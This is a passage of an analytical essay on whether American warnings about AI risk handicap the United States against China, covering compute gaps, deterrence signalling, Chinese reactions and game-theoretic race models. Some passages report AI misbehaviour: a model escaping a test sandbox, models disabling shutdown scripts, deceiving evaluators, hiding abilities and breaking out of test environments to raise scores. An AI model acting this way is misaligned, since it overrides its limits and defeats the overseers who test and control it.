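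Chips matter as much as copying. In this calculation, doubling China's compute has the same effect as halving America's. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, says that American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they rent most of the capacity in data centres abroad. In 2026 they also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a type that is normally sold for gaming and design and falls just below the export limits.

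Washington's November rules on renting compute could offset an American slowdown by slowing Chinese laboratories too. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. If American laboratories gave up half their compute and Chinese ones lost half of theirs, the ratio would stay at sixteen to one.

China is unlikely to close the gap in computing power with its own chips soon. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. The AI Futures Project concluded that China could not produce its own computing power quickly enough to matter by 2027. Engineers in China have built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, but it had not produced a working chip when Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects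 China’s growing technological ambitions* described it. These limits protect an American lead for a few years, but they are much weaker grounds for a decade-long slowdown.

The hardest assumption to test concerns AI that speeds up its own development. If AI systems do more of the research each year, a 6.5-month lead becomes a larger gap in ability each year, and the country with more compute can run more automated researchers. A limit on automated research would give up that advantage. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories do not seem close to the same breakthrough in automated research. But if they reached it some months later and faced no limit, they could speed up while the Americans held still, and would no longer need to draft behind American laboratories.

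The intuition behind Sacks's argument is most persuasive in this case, which also has the least data. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but says it is less clear how much this would accelerate AI's capabilities.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei accepts that if American laboratories slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead they would need to feel comfortable slowing down. None had a clear answer, but Qian concluded from the policies they supported that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Without a target, "get ahead first" can justify postponing regulation forever, since Americans can always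 want a bigger lead.

Anthropic comes closest to giving a number for how long a lead the United States needs. It argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation. It calls such a lead "enormously advantageous" but does not say whether a shorter one would be enough.

Whether China would take the lead depends on the kind of slowdown. Anthropic's six-week training delay would use up about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead, even if it did not slow China at all. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between model generations would use up more of the lead. A laboratory that produced two generations a year and lost the full wait each time would fall back by four to six months a year, and the lead would be gone in 13 to 20 months. The real loss should be smaller, partly because China would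 have less to copy. A permanent limit on American laboratories alone would eventually use up any lead.

Qian also thinks the fear of China has little to do with the measured gap. When benchmarks show China behind, people cite its other strengths, such as talent, electricity and data. Qian argues that none of these would matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Chinese and American laboratories train largely on data from the same, mostly Western internet, where about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese.

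The strongest reply is that these advantages build slowly. Qian's figure on researchers describes people who had already moved, but the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford data in SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. In 2025 China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added 54. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and is now Tencent's AI scientist, thinks a Chinese company could lead the world in three to five years, partly because of electricity, although he names chipmaking machines as a main obstacle. These trends do little to undermine Qian's case about a delay of a few months, but they mean that the American lead may not survive a five-year slowdown.

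### Adoption, open models and industry

A country could also have the best models and gain less from them than its rival. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Fox Business that global adoption was a "far more relevant figure" than test scores. Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Chinese firms prioritize getting AI into use at home and abroad, and many publish their models' weights to help. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country and received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024.

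Patents and robots are weak evidence of success with AI, since a patent may never lead to a product and many robots do not use frontier models. The United States is well ahead on commercial measures. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week.

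In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that total compute would matter more. He compared chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but not enough to supply the market. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory with too few chips could still train an outstanding model, but the shortage would limit how many people could use it at once.

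Slowing frontier AI development need not slow adoption. During a pause in training, American hospitals and factories could keep using existing models, and laboratories could use the chips they no longer needed for the next model to serve customers. Fist and colleagues suggest designing any pacing of development so that companies shift resources from the riskiest research to spreading the benefits of the AI they already have.

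Open models complicate a plan to hold back American releases while keeping a private lead. A business that wants to run AI on its own computers cannot use a closed American model, however good it is. Holding back American releases would also narrow the gap between Chinese open models and the best models on the market, which would make the Chinese models more attractive. Even if American laboratories kept their private lead, some of those businesses would build their systems on Chinese models and might not switch back when the next American model came out.

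## Do warnings signal weakness to Beijing?

Even if warnings didn't delay any laboratories, they could hurt the United States if they led Chinese leaders to conclude that Americans had become easier to beat or to bargain with. People who fear this usually speak of "weakness", but that word can refer to several conclusions.

The warnings of 2026 give Beijing little reason to conclude that American AI is less capable than it had thought, since they followed the attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese official could still reason that a model is less useful as a weapon or a product if its own developers cannot control it.

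Beijing might instead conclude that Americans have less will to compete, because people who fear a technology hesitate to build it. The handicap argument relies mostly on this version.

Beijing might instead see a divided country, a conclusion that requires little inference. In the same few days that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Division gives a rival reason to stir up more, for example with covert propaganda, whatever it thinks of American AI models or resolve.

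### Cheap and costly signals

Political scientists took up this problem during the Cold War, when each superpower had to guess the other's intentions from its speeches and missiles. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country's commitments depend on one another, because rivals who see it give way in one dispute will expect it to give way in the next. He also explained why words alone don't make a threat credible. A commander who burns the bridge behind his troops convinces the enemy that they will fight, because they can't retreat.

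Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from convention, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers think a government could not easily fake, such as the size of its army.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon described two ways a government can make a signal costly. It sinks costs when it takes on a cost at the outset that it bears whatever happens next, as when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when it ensures that breaking its word will hurt it later, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold it to. Words that carry neither cost are cheap talk, because a wavering government can say them as easily as a determined one.

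By these standards, an essay by the head of a laboratory is a weak signal, because it might come from a frightened executive or from one who wanted rules to hold back competitors. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a sunk cost, though a small one. A law that imposed waiting periods on every American laboratory would tie the country's hands. American companies' spending on data centres, which Beijing can follow in satellite images and company accounts, is an index of the will to compete.

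How much a warning should change Beijing's mind depends on how likely a determined country would have been to issue the same warning. Let *p* be Beijing's probability, before the warning, that Washington is losing its will to compete. Let *w* be the chance of such a warning if that is true, and *d* the chance if Washington is determined. After the warning, Beijing's probability becomes *pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

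If *w* and *d* are equal, the warning doesn't change the probability. With invented figures of 30% for *p*, 80% for *w* and 60% for *d*, the warning raises the probability only to 36%. If Beijing then observes spending on data centres that is twice as likely to come from a determined country as from a wavering one, the probability falls to 22%, below the original 30%.

The formula assumes that Chinese analysts weigh evidence impartially. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis collected many cases of leaders who fitted new information to what they already believed. Officials in Beijing may likewise read an essay on AI safety as evidence of American decline or of an American effort to contain China, depending on which they already expect.

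### Do countries acquire reputations for weakness?

Worries about looking weak usually rest on Schelling's assumption that rivals remember past signs of weakness. Several scholars checked the historical record and found that this happens less than he had supposed. Ted Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) studied what Soviet leaders and experts said after American victories and defeats in the Third World, and found that defeats such as Vietnam did not persuade them that the United States would abandon Europe or Japan.

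After studying crises before the First World War, Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character and behaviour they like by its circumstances. An adversary likes it when a country backs down, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances and does not come to see the country as weak. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders in the crises he examined judged threats by the other side's current power and interests. Western leaders continued to take Nikita Khrushchev's threats seriously even after he let his deadlines over Berlin pass without acting.

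Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that such research looks at the wrong stage of a dispute. Once a crisis has begun, a rival has already decided that a challenge is worth the risk, so past behaviour may have most of its effect earlier, by influencing which crises occur. In a statistical test, they found that a country's past actions were closely connected to the likelihood that others would start new disputes with it. They also objected to treating reputation and interests as alternatives, since rivals infer a country's interests partly from its past actions.

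Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) bears more directly on warnings because it covers statements as well as actions. Using survey experiments and archives, she found that leaders acquire personal reputations from both, and that those who speak firmly and then fail to act severely damage their reputations.

These scholars all studied threats and retreats, and a warning about a danger to everyone is neither. If Press is right, Beijing will pay more attention to the large American advantage in compute than to the warnings. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, the damage would come from a visible retreat, such as lifting the chip controls under Chinese pressure. If Lupton is right, the president's own words count heavily, and Trump spent September 2026 promising to win. The case that warnings signal weakness would be stronger if a president endorsed them and then halted American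 AI development unilaterally, because a rival could remember that as a retreat.

### Reagan and nuclear war

An American president has acknowledged a catastrophic risk to a rival before. In his State of the Union address on 25 January 1984, Ronald Reagan told the people of the Soviet Union that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He and Mikhail Gorbachev repeated the sentence in a joint statement in November 1985, after their first summit, in Geneva.

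Reagan was rearming throughout. American defence spending rose from about $134 billion in 1980 to about $253 billion in 1985, before adjusting for inflation. The money paid for new bombers and missiles, and in March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme on defences against Soviet missiles. In November 1983, two months before the address, the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on such weapons.

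Conservatives did accuse Reagan of weakness, mostly over arms control. Just before the Geneva summit, newspapers published a letter in which his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged him not to commit the United States to existing arms limits there. The attacks were fiercest in 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Howard Phillips, who led the Conservative Caucus, called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda, and the group's advertisements likened him to Neville Chamberlain. The sentence about nuclear war seems to have troubled these critics much less than arms control did.

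A more serious argument was that acknowledgment might be one-sided. Richard Pipes, a historian who later advised Reagan, argued in the magazine *Commentary* in 1977 that Soviet planners thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. If so, an American president who ruled out victory was giving up an idea that his rival still held. The newsletter Dossier similarly complains that AI doomerism has not spread in China as it has in America.

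Soviet sources mostly describe fear of American strength. From 1981 the KGB ran Operation RYaN to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later helped publish some of the operation's instructions. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoir *In Confidence* (1995) that Reagan's hard line strengthened those in Moscow who wanted to respond with a hard line of their own. In October 1986, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

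None of this suggests that Soviet leaders took Reagan's sentence as an admission of weakness. But Reagan was rearming while he gave the warning, so nobody can say how they would have interpreted the warning alone.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Reagan warned against using nuclear weapons, so he could build more of them without contradicting himself. But people who warn of losing control of AI think building it is part of the danger. An executive who gives that warning must either keep building and look insincere, or stop and fall behind competitors.

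Reagan also told Moscow something it already knew. Each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so a modest lead in warheads was worth little. By contrast, experts still disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and a lead in AI may be worth a great deal. Reagan commanded the forces he was talking about, whereas in 2026 the warnings came mainly from company heads, and the president contradicted them.

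In January 2022, China joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in a statement that repeated Reagan's sentence. China was rapidly enlarging its nuclear arsenal at the time.

### How China read the warnings of 2026

Chinese officials objected much more to what American executives said about China than to what they said about AI. Amodei's essay calling for pacing also called a Chinese lead dangerous. Two days later, on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). When a reporter asked him the next day how China assessed the risks, he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require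 practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, treated American AI as a threat because it was strong. In a 13 September essay, he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, which The Korea Times took to mean the United States.

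State newspapers were harsher. *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and *China Daily* described the executives' calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports both editorials and says *Global Times* also argued that excluding China would itself increase the risk of losing control of AI.

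The experts whom *Global Times* interviewed saw both the laboratories' "slow down" and Washington's "no moratorium" as attempts to contain China, so they did not think the two sides really disagreed. On this view, American officials want to stay ahead by moving faster, while American companies want to stay ahead by slowing others down. Someone who reasons this way will see any American policy on the speed of AI as containment.

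One of Qi's experts, the trade researcher Li Yong, called the slowdown talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Ma Jihua said Chinese progress had made American companies nervous. Both men come close to seeing weakness, but the weakness is commercial, and neither thinks the companies are really afraid of AI.

The news site Guancha described American alarm about Chinese models as "something close to panic" in its introduction to an August interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). That alarm had nothing to do with losing control of AI.

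Chinese state media also borrowed arguments from American opponents of a slowdown. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing a huge stock market listing and buying vast amounts of compute while it called for restraint. The article quoted David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture in support. If Beijing agrees with Sacks that the warnings are a commercial tactic, it has little reason to think that American laboratories have lost their resolve.

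*Global Times* chooses which experts to quote, and they are unlikely to stray far from the official line in print. Their remarks are good evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, took the warnings as a sign that American laboratories were ahead. He told reporters on 17 September that American developers, with their massive computing power, might see risks that Chinese developers could not. He said the Chinese might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks" (The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*).

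Xu's remark gives the handicap argument some support, because he responded to American warnings by recommending that China go faster. But his reason was that China was behind, and he did not suggest that he expected the United States to yield. Huawei is also China's main domestic supplier of the chips that faster development would require. Xu said the same day that the company could not make enough AI computing equipment to meet demand in China, which would make his advice hard to follow.

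He may have been wrong that Chinese developers are too far behind to face these risks. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a recent company paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint.

Chinese researchers did not describe the United States as having lost the will to compete either. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, said that Americans feared China would catch up if they slowed down, and that this fear was pushing safety aside (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). CNA reports that Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said Chinese and American experts "largely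 agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently.

### China's own acknowledgment

On the day Guo complained of fear-mongering, the Chinese authorities released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a document about the dangers of AI, at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The document runs to well over 100 pages in Chinese and English, so it is very unlikely to have been written in reply to an essay that Amodei had published two days earlier.

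The preface raises the possibility of AI escaping human control. It says that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of AI exceed human foresight and control. It calls for keeping AI under human control at all times and for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

The framework also lists specific ways control could fail. Models could gain unauthorised access, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. The framework cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task. It also describes models that broke out of test environments and into real external systems to improve their scores, behaviour that closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face.

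The same document makes promoting AI development its top priority. It lists technical risks such as poisoned training data, as well as the political risk that some countries will use monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese negotiators could use this passage to argue that American chip controls are themselves a safety problem.

China took this position before the American debate of 2026. According to The Straits Times, the first version of the framework, in 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that in May 2026 three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents.

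Since 2024, China has acknowledged that people could lose control of AI, while building it as fast as it can. Chinese officials presumably do not regard their own framework as an admission of weakness, so they are less likely to regard an American equivalent as one. However, an American warning may show Beijing how divided the United States is, because it can set off a public fight between lawmakers, voters and companies that Beijing avoids when it publishes a framework.

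### What exploitation would look like

Beijing has exploited an acknowledgment of risk only if Chinese leaders did something because of it and gained from doing so. Hostile commentary alone doesn't meet that test. Chinese leaders might, for example, demand chips in return for safety talks, or justify a surge in spending by pointing to American hesitation. An internal document that cited American fear as a reason to hold out would be even better evidence, as would a covert campaign to spread warnings of catastrophe among Americans.

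The closest documented case is about data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), one group wrote its prompts in Chinese and had ChatGPT produce social media posts that criticised American data centres and were written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, took the findings as proof that China had interfered in the debate.

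But the campaigns do not appear to have worked, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). They also targeted a debate Americans were already having, and the people behind them could have done the same if nobody had warned of catastrophe. The case is evidence that someone in China wants to deepen American divisions, though it comes from a company that needs new data centres and has an interest in discrediting people who oppose them.

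According to China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), Fox News apologised on air after the investor Kevin O'Leary alleged that Chinese money was funding opponents of data centres in Utah. According to Capelouto's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (2026), allies of the technology industry criticised Sanders for holding a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. If Beijing wanted only Americans to worry about AI, it would be strange for Chinese scholars to voice the same worry in public.

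There is no public sign that the warnings have helped Beijing in negotiations. Two months after the September warnings, Washington tightened its rules on rented computing power, and Beijing has not obviously won better access to chips in exchange for discussing safety. Rapley writes that the Chinese authorities would happily let the United States slow down but do not intend to do so themselves. He names no official, but the attitude is plausible, since a government that expects its rival to slow down anyway has little reason to offer anything in return. Better evidence may exist in Chinese archives, but outsiders could read much of what Gorbachev told his Politburo only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

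### Suspicion of containment

Chinese sources offer much more evidence of suspicion that the warnings are a trap than of contempt for American weakness. If Beijing thinks the warnings are a trap, it will ignore them or refuse to join a slowdown, rather than press for concessions as it would if it thought Washington was weak.

In 1976, Jervis described two models of conflict that call for opposite responses. In the deterrence model, an aggressor doubts the other side's resolve, and the remedy is firmness. In the spiral model, two frightened countries each mistake the other's precautions for aggression, and firmness makes the conflict worse.

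An American who warns about AI can therefore avoid seeming weak by taking a harder line on China, but that strengthens the suspicion that the warning is meant to contain China. Amodei combined his call for pacing with support for chip controls, so it would be hard to mistake his essay for surrender. But those controls made Chinese commentators suspect containment. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

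Chinese suspicion of American warnings does not shorten the American lead, so it adds little to the argument that warnings handicap the United States. The main danger is that Chinese developers may dismiss a true warning about losing control as an American trick, and so take fewer precautions with models only months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Chinese suspicion of containment would remain even if Americans stopped warning about catastrophe. Qi's experts also saw the American refusal to slow down as containment, and the Action Plan's references to global dominance had already drawn a complaint in Shanghai in 2025.

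## What winning is worth if control may be lost

A country that gives up part of its lead for safety accepts a higher chance that its rival wins in return for a lower chance that AI escapes human control. The last premise of the handicap argument is that this is a bad trade for the United States, because a Chinese lead would be worse than the accident risk that restraint removes. No historical case can test this premise, so researchers have used mathematical models, experiments and simulation games to work out how rivals choose between speed and safety.

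### Why rivals cut safety

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could work if it ignored safety, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would ruin all the teams. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

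The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which is also the follower's chance of surviving if it wins. If the follower stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a study of whether AI companies should pledge to give away part of any enormous profits, gives this formula.

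With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. A larger lead makes the race safer, as people who want to "get ahead first" argue, but halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that extra teams can increase the danger, because the two fastest are then likely to be closer together.

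The risk can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, a team that cuts safety may cause a disaster when it would have won anyway, so both do best with a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, they cut safety almost to nothing whenever the gap is small. The average gap is one third, so the average safety level falls to about 0.33 and the risk rises to 67%.

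This result concerns knowledge of who is ahead, and it does not count against warnings about how dangerous AI is, because the teams in the model already know the danger. By this reasoning, a laboratory that publishes its test scores may make rivals hurry by showing them how close they are, whereas reporting that its AI system deceived its evaluators informs rivals about a danger they share.

### Racing or pausing

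In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies. The paper is a preprint from May 2026 that has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It describes two states that could build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Each state either races, with ordinary precautions, or pauses to make development as safe as possible. Four quantities determine which choice is better:

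- the capability gap, which is how far the leader is ahead of the follower;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing costs nothing to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled AI, measured against the benefit of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, which determines how far luck can overturn the leader's advantage.

If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. There is no such risk if the winner paused. Racing also makes a state faster, and so more likely to beat a rival that pauses.

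Roussel and colleagues look for pairs of choices that neither state would want to change on its own, and find four possible situations. In one, Safe Harmony, both fear catastrophe so much that each does best to pause. In another, Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than the ruin they may recognise the race could bring. Preemption is most likely when the two are nearly level. In a third, Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race otherwise, so the outcome depends on how much they trust each other.

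The remaining situation, Subversion, is a mathematical version of the argument that precautions handicap the leader. The leader fears catastrophe and expects to stay ahead, so it pauses. The follower fears the consequences less and sees a chance to overtake, so it races.

### A threshold worked through

The appendix gives a formula for each state's decision. The follower will join a pause if

*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *P* − 1

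Here *C* is the cost of uncontrolled AI, *W* is the winner's advantage, and *s* is the safety level of a state that races, which is 0.85. *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing, and equals (1 − *s*) divided by the technological uncertainty.

One of the paper's examples sets technological uncertainty at 0.1. At that value, if the United States leads with a 75% chance of winning and the contest is winner-takes-all (*W* = 1), *B* is 1.5 and the right-hand side is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.75 − 1, or about 2.88.

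On the model's scale, a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0 in a winner-takes-all contest, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. When *C* is 2.88, catastrophe is 3.88 units below victory, while defeat is one unit below it. So China would join an American pause only if it thought catastrophe at least 3.9 times as bad as an American victory. This ratio is easier to interpret than *C*, and *C* and *W* affect decisions in the model only through it.

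The same example gives these chances:

| Choices | United States wins safely | China wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| United States pauses, China races | 40% | 51% | 9% |
| United States races, China pauses | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| Both pause | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Both states do better if both pause than if both race. But once the United States has paused, China can raise its chance of a safe victory from 25% to 51% by accepting a 9% chance of catastrophe.

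If the United States pauses alone, its chance of a safe victory falls from 64% to 40%, and the risk of catastrophe falls by less than half because China may still win carelessly. By another formula in the appendix, the pause is worthwhile only if Americans think catastrophe is at least 4.9 times as bad as a Chinese victory. If they do, they should pause even if the handicap argument is right that restraint gives up part of the American lead.

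### When only one side believes the warning

Roussel and colleagues assume catastrophe would be equally bad for both states and leave differing beliefs to later work. But each state's decision depends only on its own estimate of how bad catastrophe would be and on what it expects the other to do, so the formulas also work when the two estimates differ. The next table applies them to the same example with invented estimates. Each estimate is the number of times worse a state thinks catastrophe would be than its rival's victory.

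| American estimate | Chinese estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Both race |
| 4 | 3 | Both race |
| 6 | 3 | The United States pauses and China races |
| 3 | 6 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 6 | 6 | Both pause |

Suppose both countries start with an estimate of 3 and Americans begin to warn of catastrophe. If the warnings raise the American estimate to 4 and leave China's at 3, the outcome stays the same. If they raise the American estimate to 6 and leave China's at 3, the result is Subversion, which is what Sacks and Johnson fear. If they raise both estimates to 6, both countries pause, and neither gains by ending its pause.

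In this example, Subversion can happen only if the two countries disagree about the danger. If they agree, any estimate high enough to make the United States pause alone would also make China join. With a larger lead, shared estimates can produce Subversion, but only when the leader's chance of winning is above about 79%, because a leader that far ahead risks little by pausing and the follower still has a lot to gain by racing.

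The example also suggests that a joint pause depends more on the follower, China, than on the leader, the United States. The United States would join if it thought catastrophe at least 1.3 times as bad as a Chinese victory, while China would have to think it at least 3.9 times as bad as an American one. An American campaign that persuades only Americans is therefore the riskiest kind. This makes Chinese suspicion that the warnings are a trap a more serious problem, although Beijing's own framework on AI safety shows that it already has some concern about the risks.

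Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is rising and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence is mostly Western. They cite a YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, Biden's order on AI, and the safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Under their model, rising fear in the West alone could lead to Subversion.

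### What the model leaves out

The word "pause" is misleading here because a state that pauses in this model can still win, and when both pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues call the policy a moratorium, but they model it as slower development with every precaution. Under a real ban, nobody would win or enjoy the benefits while it lasted.

The assumption that a careful winner faces no risk is also optimistic, because researchers do not know how to make superintelligence safe even with plenty of time. If careful development still carried a 5% risk in the example above, China would join a pause only if it thought catastrophe was at least about 5.5 times as bad as an American victory, rather than 3.9 times.

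The 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues chose from surveys of AI researchers, matters more. Median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of respondents gave outcomes that severe at least a 10% chance. The surveys covered advanced AI in general, so they do not measure how much of the danger comes from racing. If racing carried only a 5% risk and sped a state up by the same amount, China's threshold would rise to almost 12. People who think the danger is small can therefore accept the whole model and still conclude that racing is sensible.

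Other assumptions make a pause look too easy or too hard. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to be sensible in fewer situations when more than two countries are involved. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although companies and parties within it also compete with one another. They describe technological uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so the number actually measures how much luck matters. If it doubles while the capability gap stays the same, China's threshold falls from 3.9 to 2.2, because neither side can count on winning by racing.

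In the model, each state chooses once and cannot check on the other. A real government could pause on the condition that its rival did the same, watch for new data centres and resume if it saw cheating. Subversion would then be hard to sustain, because the follower would lose its advantage as soon as the leader noticed. But a follower that could hide its work would still gain time, so the value of a conditional pause depends on how quickly the leader could detect cheating.

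A choice between only racing and pausing also leaves out most proposals. Amodei wants laboratories to wait between model generations, and Sacks accepts targeted measures. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option could have a "Goldilocks-zone" where it is the best choice, but they have not modelled this.

### Evidence from people playing races

People may not act like the calculating rivals in models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Fernández Domingos and Han in July 2026, reports an online experiment in which paid volunteers played competing technology companies. The analysis covers 338 people, of whom about 44% were South African and 11% were Polish.

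The participants played in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, while a single round paid at most 2.4. A player who had chosen Unsafe and won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's risk rose with the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe.

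Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The results about competition are weaker evidence because they come from analyses the researchers added later.

The clearest of these results is that people copied their opponents. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This figure applies when the two players were level and the player's own last choice was Safe.

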